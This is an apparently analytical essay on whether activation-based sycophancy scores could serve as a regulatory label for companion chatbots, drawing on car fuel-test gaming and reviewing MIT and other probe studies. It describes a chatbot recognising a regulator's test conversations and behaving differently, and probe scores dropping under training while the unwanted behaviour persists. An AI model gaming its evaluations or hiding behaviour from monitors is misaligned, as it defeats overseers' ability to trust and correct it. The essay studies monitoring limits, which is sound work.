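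barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes a British study in which hygiene scores from trained inspectors, who followed a consistent procedure, were associated with contamination in food samples. Diners also respond to scores if they see them when choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper on San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, which gives some support to threshold warnings.

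Software would avoid some of New York's trouble, since the same program should give nearly the same activation score each time it processes the same text. But examiners would have to choose the text, and two who tested a companion chatbot with different conversations could disagree as much as two restaurant inspectors. A regulator could check how much examiners disagree by having several teams score the same chatbots before it published anything.

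### How carmakers beat the fuel test

In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Phillip Leslie warned of a different danger, that health insurers might change their behavior to get the best report card grade even if the criteria were not ideal. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. European carmakers are an unusually well-documented case.

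In the old European fuel test, a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Carmakers paid the laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid them from submitting modified cars. They removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to do especially well at the test speeds.

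Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the gap between cars' official fuel ratings and their fuel use on the road. In a 2019 version of the paper, they describe using fuel card records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but it averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy over this period was false.

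Most of these drivers had company cars, so they may not have been typical. But the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), a research group, found a similar pattern in figures reported by users of a German website. Between 2009 and 2022, average official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer, after adjusting for a change of test, while emissions on the road fell from 172 to 162 grams. Of the 28-gram official improvement, 18 grams, or 64%, appeared only in laboratory tests.

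For roughly a decade before 2007, car advertisements and consumer labels used ratings from the same test, and the gap between rated and actual fuel use stayed small. It widened after the European Union set emission limits with heavy fines and national governments began to tax cars according to their ratings. Companies might therefore game a sycophancy score less if it only informed users than if it decided whether they could market a chatbot to children.

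Carmakers gained from gaming the ratings because it was cheaper than making cars more efficient. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers gained too, even those whom the ratings fooled. Honest compliance would have pushed carmakers to sell more efficient models that customers liked less. Gaming spared carmakers some of that cost, and in the researchers' simulations the resulting lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate ratings. But gaming harmed the climate, and in the 2019 version of their paper the researchers value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, based on $40 per ton of carbon dioxide.

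This result depends on the emission limits. When the researchers simulated a market without them, gaming hurt buyers, mainly because carmakers charged more for cars that only seemed efficient. A sycophancy label without a limit on sycophancy would be closer to that market. Companies would have less reason to game the label, but if they did, users could pay for frankness they didn't get.

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loopholes. In 2015 it admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. If a chatbot company knew the regulator's test conversations, it could cheat in a similar way by switching to a franker system prompt whenever one of them began.

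### Repairing the test

Europe's first fix was to phase in a new test from 2017, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which resembles real driving more closely. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap in the German website's data peaked at around 37% for cars registered in 2016, under the old test. An earlier ICCT study put the gap at about 8% in 2018 for cars rated under the new test. The change helped, but the gap then grew again, reaching 11 or 12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

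The second repair was to measure fuel use on the road in every new car with a combustion engine. Since 2021, these cars have had to carry a device that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel. In the European Commission's first report on the results, which covered cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their official ratings and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues later applied their own method to the official data on about 8 million cars. They put the gap for combustion and ordinary hybrid cars at 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Their figures are higher than those from the German website, but both sources show a slight rise.

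Plug-in hybrids, which run on both fuel and a battery charged from the mains, were much worse. MLex's *Actual CO2 emissions from new EU passenger vehicles show discrepancies* (2024) reports the Commission's finding that they emitted about 3.5 times as much CO2 as in laboratory tests. Díaz and colleagues found a ratio of about five for cars registered in 2023. The main reason is that the official calculation assumes people drive on electricity far more than they do.

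This can improve a rating without reducing emissions. Suppose a carmaker sells ten petrol cars, each rated at 130 grams per kilometer but emitting 155 on the road. It then replaces two of them with plug-in hybrids rated at 31 grams, which also emit 155 on the road. The average rating falls by 15%, from 130 to about 110, while average emissions on the road stay the same. In Europe as a whole, excluding zero-emission cars, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%.

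This can happen without any carmaker cheating if the test is based on a wrong assumption about how people use the product. Similarly, a sycophancy test made up of short, practical questions could give a good score to a companion chatbot that becomes much more flattering over months of intimate conversation.

A third repair is independent testing of cars already in use. The United States has done this for many years, and the gap grew much less there than in Europe, according to an older ICCT statement republished as Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. This suggests that independent testing helps, but American rules were also more explicit about how to prepare a car for the test, which may explain part of the difference. A 2019 European regulation requires national authorities to check official ratings by testing cars in use, according to the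 European Commission's report. Europe's gap has kept growing slowly since then.

Penalties have the weakest record so far, partly because Europe based them on the official rating. When the EU announced its emission limits, carmakers faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they changed nothing. They could avoid it by improving the car or just its test result.

The Commission is working on a correction that would make gaming less worthwhile. If a carmaker's gap grew, its future emission targets would tighten to compensate. Díaz and colleagues think this could start as early as 2027, but it has not yet been tried.

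A chatbot regulator could copy this approach by checking samples of real conversations and tightening a company's limit if its chatbots flattered people more than their official scores indicated. But the device in a car records little more than fuel, electricity and distance, and authorities collect the readings at inspections only if the owner consents. Checking a companion chatbot in use would mean reading some of the most private things its users write.

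## How a chatbot's activations become a behavior score

Software might be able to check a companion chatbot in use without anyone reading its users' conversations. It could compute an activation score after each message and report only that score. This would protect privacy better than reading transcripts, but the score would be useful only if it tracks how the chatbot behaves.

### From opposite instructions to a trait vector

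The MIT group describes its method most fully in its second study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, and built vectors for empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They followed the same steps for each trait:

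1. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts. In one pair for empathy, the first prompt asked for compassion and genuine care, and the second told the chatbot to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings as irrelevant.
2. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, which gave 400 responses.
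3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped refusals, responses to the trait prompts that scored below 50, and responses to the opposite prompts that scored above 50.
4. They averaged the activations over each remaining response and then over each group of responses. Subtracting the average for the opposite behavior from the average for the trait gave the trait vector, v.

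This method worked poorly at first for toxicity and sycophancy, two of the traits a regulator would care about most, because Llama refused some requests and the judge misclassified some responses. The researchers solved this by generating five responses for each combination of prompt and question and switching to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

To score a chatbot, the software takes the activation vector, a, at the last token of the user's message. A token is a word or part of a word, and this is the last one the network processes before it starts to reply. The score is

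s = a·v / ‖v‖²

The dot product a·v multiplies each number in a by the matching number in v and adds the results. The denominator, ‖v‖², is the squared length of v.

In this model, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose the activations for sycophantic responses average (3, 1) and those for honest responses average (1, 0). The trait vector is the difference, (2, 1), and its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. If a user's message produces the activation (2, 2), its dot product with the trait vector is 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, and the score is 6/5, or 1.2.

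Every layer of the network has its own trait vector. The researchers used layer 11, whose scores did best in their validation test. To put the six traits on a common scale, they ran simulated conversations with system prompts written to push each trait to its extremes, then divided positive scores by the highest score they had seen and negative scores by the lowest. If the highest sycophancy score was 2, a score of 1.2 would become 0.6, and the display would show the chatbot as 60% sycophantic.

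### Where zero falls

The display treats any score above zero as sycophantic and any score below zero as honest. In the two-number example, this would be a mistake:

| Activation | Score | Score after subtracting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sycophantic response (3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| New message (2, 2) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Midpoint of the two averages (2, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average honest response (1, 0) | 0.4 | −0.5 |

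Even the average honest response has a positive score, so the display would label it sycophantic. The formula puts the two averages exactly 1 apart, but it does not put zero between them. Someone has to center the scores by subtracting the midpoint's score, here 0.9, from each one.

Neither MIT paper describes this step. Both rescale the scores around the original zero, which changes a score's size but not its sign, so the criticism applies to both. How much the criticism matters depends on where a model's activations lie, which could differ by trait.

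In one conversation in the second study, the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, although its replies seemed supportive. The user gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, which Karny and colleagues count as a large error by the user. They may be right, but a misplaced zero point could produce the same disagreement between the score and the rating.

Subtracting the midpoint might not fully solve the problem. The trait vector comes from activations averaged over whole responses, while the score uses a single token from before the response begins, where activations may have a different typical value. A safer reference would be the same model's scores at that token under neutral instructions.

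### What the validation tested

Both studies checked their scores against system prompts written to express a trait at a chosen strength. In the second study, for example, the researchers might ask Claude for a prompt that expressed empathy "at a level of 3 on a scale of 10". Both studies reported how closely the activation scores followed the requested levels as R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with the requested level explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

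The first study used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 25 test prompts per trait. The fit was good for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity (R² between 0.73 and 0.90), weaker for sycophancy and encouragement (0.56 to 0.57), and poor for hallucination, or making up facts (0.34). Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that refusals left them with fewer good examples for the safety-related traits.

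In the second study, R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. The researchers had moved to a larger model, used 100 test prompts per trait and improved the sycophancy vector, so it is unclear which change helped most. They had also dropped hallucination, the trait with the worst result. The test was somewhat easy because half its questions came from the set used to build the vectors, and the researchers chose the layer that did best on that same test.

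A bigger limitation is that the test used the trait level requested in the prompt as the right answer. A high R² shows that the score rises when an AI-written prompt asks for more of a trait, but not that the chatbot's replies contain more of it, let alone that they do more harm. Three people, including one of the researchers, rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of about one point out of ten. They did not rate the chatbot's replies.

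*The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave language models personas, such as an agreeable one, and compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior in tests. The personas reliably changed the self-descriptions but mostly did not change the behavior. A sycophancy score that tracked only the persona in a system prompt could therefore poorly predict how much the chatbot flatters people.

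The second study also tested whether users' messages could change the scores. Claude wrote messages meant to elicit each trait, and the researchers measured the change after each one. With a helpful-assistant persona, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, and those meant to elicit toxicity raised the toxicity score by 0.24. Messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 with that persona and by 0.14 with a role-playing persona.

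The researchers took these results as confirmation that the scores change in the right direction. But the small change in the sycophancy score has two possible explanations. The chatbot may have resisted the invitation to flatter, in which case the score was accurate, or it may have flattered the user without much effect on the score. Someone would have to rate the replies to find out, and the study did not report such ratings.

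Karny and colleagues argue against relying on the text because a model might decide to give in to a user's biases without showing it in its reply, and activations could reveal that decision. This is the best argument for looking inside the model. However, they built the vectors from responses in which a judge could see the trait, and they did not test the scores on cases where the trait was not visible in the text.

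### Evidence from other models and tests

Other research gives better evidence that trait vectors capture something real. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which the MIT method builds on, reports experiments on the same Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers tested whether trait vectors affect behavior by adding them to a model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

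The researchers also compared activations with the replies that followed. Across system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, activation along the trait's vector was higher just before responses that showed the trait. This link to actual replies is closer to what a regulator needs than a match with requested intensity, although the prompts were still designed to bring out the trait. Anthropic suggested that such measurements could help users know "what kind of model they're talking to".

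In a third experiment, the researchers used the vectors to pick samples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, then trained models on them. The samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models. Some of these samples, such as requests for romantic role-play, would not have looked sycophantic to a human reader. The vector therefore contains information that is hard to see in the text, which partly supports the MIT group's argument.

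However, a vector that steers a model well may not be the best one for measuring its behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best changed the model's behavior was closer to a simple difference between averages than the direction that best detected the concept was. The MIT method uses this difference between averages.

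In the two-number example, suppose the second number varies a lot with the topic of conversation and has little to do with flattery. A change of topic that raises it by 2 would raise the sycophancy score by 0.4, even if the chatbot were no more sycophantic. A better detector would give less weight to numbers that vary widely within each group of responses. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the simple method for efficiency and that more complex methods might be more accurate.

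Much of the other evidence concerns probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something from a model's activations. Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC. For a sycophancy probe, this is the chance that a random sycophantic example scores higher than a random non-sycophantic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

Probes can detect one kind of sycophancy and miss another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Each had an AUC above 0.90 on the kind it was trained for. When each probe was tested on the other kind, AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the second MIT study. Training one probe on both kinds avoided the loss. A legal standard would therefore have to specify which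 kinds of sycophancy the training examples must cover, because a kind left out might not show up in the score.

The MIT display calls the opposite of sycophancy "honest", which is also risky. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for truthfulness were almost perfect on the type of statement they were trained on but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Probes trained on sycophancy did not carry over to other kinds of truth and falsehood either. A chatbot with a low sycophancy score could still mislead people in other ways, so labeling it honest would overstate what the score shows.

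Some results are more favorable. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes for deception and sycophancy worked better on unfamiliar datasets with directions derived from personas than with raw activations. This suggests that trait vectors can filter out some irrelevant variation. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors still worked well when different models wrote the opposing prompts, so a standard might not have to depend on one company's model. However, that test used the vectors for steering, so it doesn't establish that behavior scores would also be stable.

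### Comparing one chatbot with another

Activation scores have no common unit across models, so users can't compare them the way they compare grams of sugar in two cereals. Even the typical size of activations differs greatly between models. By one measure in Sadeghi and Becker's study, the variance of activations was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

The scoring formula corrects for this difference in scale. If every activation in the two-number example were 100 times as large, the dot product and the squared length would both grow 10,000-fold, and the score would still be 1.2. But a score also depends on how the model behaved when the researchers told it to be sycophantic. Suppose one company's model responds to that instruction with mild praise, while another's calls every user a genius. For each model, the distance between its honest and sycophantic averages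 counts as 1. If both chatbots were halfway along their own scales, they would get the same centered score, even though the second flattered people much more. Rescaling each model by its own extremes, as the MIT group does, would not fix this.

The recipe can also fail to produce a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to give "evil" responses, there were none to average, so the researchers used a vector from a modified version of the model. A regulator would need a rule for such cases, since a missing score could mean that a model is unusually safe or just that it is hard to measure.

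The audit also found that the two models gave almost identical results for 17 traits relevant to therapists, such as empathy and excessive validation. For 16 of them, whether the models showed the trait by default matched a psychologist's view of whether it was desirable. The models differed much more on 19 general personality traits. Qwen showed three of these strongly without steering, and gpt-oss showed seven. This could be a real difference in character, so it does not necessarily count against the method. But gpt-oss also rated how strongly both models showed each trait, which may have skewed the comparison.

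One way to make scores comparable would be to use the same measuring tool on every model, but ordinary probes do not allow this. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. The probes did no better than guessing, because the same position in the activation vector means different things in the two models.

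Bakker and Louizos found a partial solution. They ran the same several hundred reference texts through every model, then described each piece of text by how closely its activations resembled those for the reference texts. A probe trained on these similarities in one model could then work in another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance in tests on trivia, unsafe content and math problems. Sadeghi and Becker used a different method to translate between models and kept 81% to 91% for truthfulness and sentiment.

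Some probes failed completely when moved to another model, which the averages don't show. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes for correct answers on one trivia test to Llama-3.2-3B, the model in the first MIT study, the probes performed close to chance. A transferred probe for correct math answers had an AUC of 52% on gpt-oss-20b, where 50% is chance. In both cases, a probe trained on the model itself worked well, so the model's activations contained the information but the transferred probe could not detect it. A regulator would therefore have to test each transfer separately.

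Neither team tested sycophancy, and both measured whether a probe could rank examples within a single model. A label's scores must also be comparable across models, because users will assume that two chatbots with the same score are equally sycophantic. A regulator could try to make the scores comparable by asking people to rate replies from every chatbot and converting each model's activation scores to match those ratings. But the regulator could then publish the ratings of what the chatbots say instead of the activation scores.

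### Small changes in wording

A legal score should not change much when someone rewords a system prompt without changing its meaning. In the first MIT study, shorter prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens added noise to the longer prompts. This explanation is puzzling because their formula uses only the final token of the prompt.

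Punctuation and length can change the score, so one study required participants to write at least 100 characters with proper grammar. A regulator could impose the same rule on official test prompts, but people who make companion chatbots often write in fragments and lists. A company could also find out which harmless changes in punctuation or length lowered its score.

The problem may be solvable. When Bakker and Louizos replaced their standard trivia prompt with a minimal one, their transferred probes' performance changed by only about one percentage point. But this tested whether the probes could still rank answers, and scores can change in size even when the ranking stays the same.

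### Updates and legal limits

Companies change their models often, and a trait vector measured on one version may not work on the next. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models and tested the same probes again.

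Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, caused a large drop in performance (at least 0.05 in AUC) in 43% to 54% of cases. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely did so in only about 1% to 3% of cases. Companies often fine-tune a chatbot to change its manner, so a sycophancy score might be least reliable just after a company has tried to make its chatbot less sycophantic.

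New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still there but had moved. Duan also found a repair that doesn't require labeling new examples. He ran the same texts through the old and new versions and used the differences to realign the activations. This recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is also somewhat reassuring, since it found persona vectors informative at many stages of training. But it cautions that they summarize a model's behavior without fully explaining the mechanism.

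Threshold warnings can also mislead because an update can shift all the scores without changing their order. Suppose an update adds 1 to the first number of every activation in the two-number example. If the regulator keeps using the old trait vector, every score rises by 0.4. A chatbot that scored 1.2 now scores 1.6 and exceeds a legal limit of 1.5, although it may be no more sycophantic than before.

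*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied probes that flag harmful requests. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed when the underlying model changed to another public version. In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC barely changed in any of the tests, so a company that checked only AUC would have missed these changes.

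Resetting the threshold with a stored set of harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine tests in the study's first half. A regulator could require a similar reset for sycophancy after every update. The regulator would first need an agreed set of conversations in which the chatbot was not sycophantic, and someone would have to confirm that the new version's replies were not sycophantic either.

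Regular recalibration cannot guarantee that a score stays accurate if a company trains its model to improve the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall during training while the unwanted behavior persists. Carmakers similarly improved their cars' laboratory results more than the cars themselves.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

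The MIT group chose Llama partly because anyone can download it and read its activations. Most commercial chatbots are closed, so the company that makes the chatbot would have to compute the score itself or give a regulator's experts access to the model.

The technology should not be an obstacle for large companies. The software already processes the user's message before the chatbot replies, so computing a dot product adds little work. Bakker and Louizos note that companies already use activation probes to catch misuse of public chatbots, and Shire and Kim give Google's Gemini as an example. Catching misuse is easier than labeling, however, because a company can tune a probe to its own model and doesn't need results comparable with a competitor's.

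It is also unclear how well the MIT results apply to leading commercial models. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and leading models are far larger. Size alone may not be a serious barrier. In one test, Bakker and Louizos developed a probe for correct answers on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On a Llama model with 70 billion, it worked almost as well as a probe trained on that larger model. But none of these studies reports a comparable result for sycophancy.

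## Experiments that showed activation scores to users

Even an accurate activation score is useless to people who ignore or misread it. The MIT group has run two experiments, with 326 people in total, to see how users respond to such scores. Earlier, a Harvard and Google team tested a similar display on 19 people.

### Designing a companion with a display

In the first MIT study, Karny and colleagues asked 80 Americans to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give them emotional support in difficult times. Participants then predicted how the chatbot would behave on eight scales, such as one from sycophantic to honest. Next, 42 of them saw a static display of the chatbot's activation scores, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the prompt, although doing so erased the conversation.

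The researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits, for a total of 16, and left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored above zero on it. For 11 of the other 15, people's predictions differed significantly from the scores. People expected their chatbots to be more honest (d = 1.06), more empathetic (d = 0.74) and less sycophantic (d = 0.42) than the scores indicated.

In his MIT interview, Pataranutaporn describes this as a blind spot, but the count of 11 overstates it. Each participant gave a single answer on the scale from sycophantic to honest, so someone who put a chatbot too close to the honest end could add to both the "honest" and "sycophantic" errors.

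The errors also depend on how the researchers converted ratings into scores. If a participant gave empathy 8 out of 10, they treated that as a predicted score of 0.6. Participants could not know how much empathy a score of 1 stood for. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look too extreme. A badly placed zero point could also explain some of the errors, including the largest, in which participants greatly underestimated how "serious" their chatbots would be.

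People were better at judging which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated positively with the activation scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

People made these predictions before anyone saw the display, so the predictions don't measure whether it helped. The researchers found no difference afterward between people who saw the display and people who didn't. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others. The two groups' finished chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and those who saw the display were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

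This result is discouraging for a label because the conditions were unusually good. The display appeared just when people were making a decision, and by the researchers' own measure, it gave them information they didn't have. People could also act on it by editing a few sentences, which is much easier than leaving a companion they have known for months.

Some participants noticed a warning. One had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the display that these traits had little weight, and then reported that "the bot presented false information". But most participants had little reason to change anything, because both groups rated their satisfaction with the character they had created at around 6 out of 7.

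The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Its results are consistent with anything from about 0.4 fewer prompts per person to 0.5 more, so it could not have detected an effect as small as that of calorie labels. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that people may need several sessions to learn to use the display. They also propose prompting users to stop and think about the scores.

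Participants still liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. A regulator who surveyed users about a pilot label could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the label had no effect.

### Did the display raise trust?

After the chat, people who had seen the display rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = .042, d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues kept this finding in the abstract of their published 2026 version, along with the 11 misjudged traits and the lack of change in people's designs.

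The evidence that the display caused the extra trust is weak. Participants had also rated their trust before the display appeared, and the group that was about to see it already trusted their chatbots somewhat more. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, which was not significant. Trust then changed by similar amounts in the two groups (p = .437). Karny and colleagues describe the groups as following similar paths to different endpoints, which implies that they started at different levels of trust.

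The result was also the only significant one among the ten survey comparisons the paper lists. If the display had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

In the second MIT study, by contrast, trust rose by 0.27 points among people who saw no display and did not rise among those who saw one. Together, the two studies are not good evidence that activation scores make people more trusting, though a label could still create misplaced trust, as privacy policies do.

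### Static and live displays

The second study tested whether a display helps people judge a chatbot during a conversation. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 Americans, who each had two ten-minute chats. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see no display, 85 a static one based on the system prompt, and 80 a live one.

Each participant talked to an ordinary assistant in one chat and a role-playing character in the other. The character's system prompt described it as bold and independent, and willing to play any role the user proposed. Participants read the prompt and rated the chatbot on six traits, then rated it again after the chat.

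Besides updating the scores, the live display charted how a trait had changed over the conversation. After every message, it also picked the trait that had changed most, announced a "Behavioral Swing" in the chat, and made the relevant parts of the screen pulse. The experiment tested these features only together, so a regulator can't tell from it which ones a live display would need. The alert appeared even when the largest change was small. Users may tolerate that for ten minutes, but people who use a companion chatbot every day would probably learn to ignore the alert.

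To measure accuracy, the researchers compared people's ratings with the activation scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1 after conversion. They calculated the calibration error by squaring the gaps on the six traits, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. For example, if someone rated a chatbot 0.4 on every trait and the scores were all −0.2, the calibration error would be 0.6.

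The main test measured error as the difference between people's ratings after the chat and the average scores over the whole conversation. People who saw either display had smaller errors than those who saw neither (d = −0.36). If errors follow a bell curve, a random person from the display groups would have a smaller error than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

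The live display did better than the static one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the average score over the conversation (d = −0.32, p = .037). When they used the scores at the beginning or end instead, they found no significant difference between the two displays. They argue that the average is the right comparison because the task asked people to judge the whole conversation. This is reasonable, but they did not preregister the study, so there is no public record that they chose the main measure before seeing the results.

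The displays helped mostly with the role-playing character, whose scores varied more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label companion chatbots, since many of them play a character, but it also suggests that labeling plain assistants would achieve less.

Only the group without a display became significantly more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, with their self-rating rising by 0.41 points out of 7 (p = .046). Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differed significantly.

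The paper also describes four participants in detail. One of them, P234, saw the static display with the assistant and used it to guide their ratings. The researchers interpreted strongly negative sycophancy scores as honest, and the chatbot's score was strongly negative on at least 10 of 13 turns. P234 still rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic at the end, almost the same rating as before the chat. The static display may have encouraged P234 to stick with a first impression.

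P224, the user who gave top marks for empathy to a chatbot with a negative empathy score, had access to the live display but chose not to use it. P224 explained, "I can read how the AI responded". If P224 read the replies correctly, the chatbot's empathy score was wrong.

### Accurate compared with what?

P224's case shows the main weakness of the second study, which used the activation scores both as the information on the display and as the correct answers. If the software had displayed random numbers and the researchers had marked people's ratings against those same numbers, people who saw the display would still have done better than people who did not. The experiment therefore shows that people learned something from the display, but not that they became better judges of how the chatbot behaved.

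The results from the first chat, when nobody had a display, also raise doubts about using activation scores to judge participants' accuracy. Participants' errors were larger after ten minutes of conversation than before it. With the assistant, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Karny and colleagues infer that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behavior. But the errors may have grown because the scores don't describe what participants were seeing.

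In other cases, the score seems to have matched the replies. P146, who had the static display, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" although the display showed it as slightly empathetic. The display was out of date. By the time P146 began asking about retirement accounts, the live score, which P146 could not see, had dropped to −0.65, and P146's final rating was −0.7.

P229's chatbot also got a negative empathy score, averaging −0.46 over nine questions about national politics and retirement savings. P229 expected a score of 0.4 but changed the estimate to −0.4 after watching the live display, which made P229 one of the most accurate participants in the group. But an answer about retirement savings can be dry without being unkind. If the score falls whenever the subject is practical, P229 may have learned to call a chatbot unempathetic for answering practical questions in a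 businesslike way.

Karny and colleagues argue that participants didn't succeed just by seeing the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining many readings instead of copying one. This shows that participants did some work, but if they did it by averaging the readings, they were still learning to read the display.

Their other defense is that the model's text may hide a disposition to give in to the user, which is also their argument for looking inside the model. If it does, other people rating the text would miss the disposition too.

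A hidden disposition matters less for flattery than for purposes such as catching a model that is planning to deceive its users. Flattery affects people through what they read, so a disposition to flatter has no effect unless the chatbot acts on it. The score would be useful if an early rise predicted flattery later in the conversation, because it could then warn users before they saw any.

It would be fairly easy to test whether a live display helps people judge a chatbot's behavior, because the researchers recorded the conversations and computed scores after every message, even for people who saw no display. Independent judges could rate the chatbot's replies without seeing the scores. The researchers could then check whether the scores predicted those ratings, and whether people who saw a display came closer to the judges' view than people who did not. If so, the case for a live display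 would be much stronger.

Until someone does this, the finding is also a reason to worry about who controls the display. If people move toward whatever numbers they see, they will probably move toward false ones too. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could slightly lower the displayed sycophancy score to make its product look safer. They add that users might come to depend on the display and lose some of their own sense of how a chatbot behaves.

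Both experiments probably also overstate how much attention people would give a label. In the second, participants had to click to reveal each sentence of the system prompt and pass a comprehension check, and they were told to watch how the chatbot's personality changed. Few people would study a chart that closely in ordinary use. Nutrition labels also had a much larger effect in a French laboratory than in supermarkets.

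The chats were also far shorter than the relationships that cause the most concern, which can last for months. Neither study measured whether people switched chatbots, spent less time with one, made better decisions or came to less harm, which are the effects a regulator would hope for.

### A display that people could check

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a live display that used activations in a Llama model to show what the chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had a better way to check accuracy because they could compare most of these inferences with what people reported about themselves.

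After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, it was right less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

Users could also click an arrow to change the chatbot's representation of them, then see how its answer changed. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they lowered the user's socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

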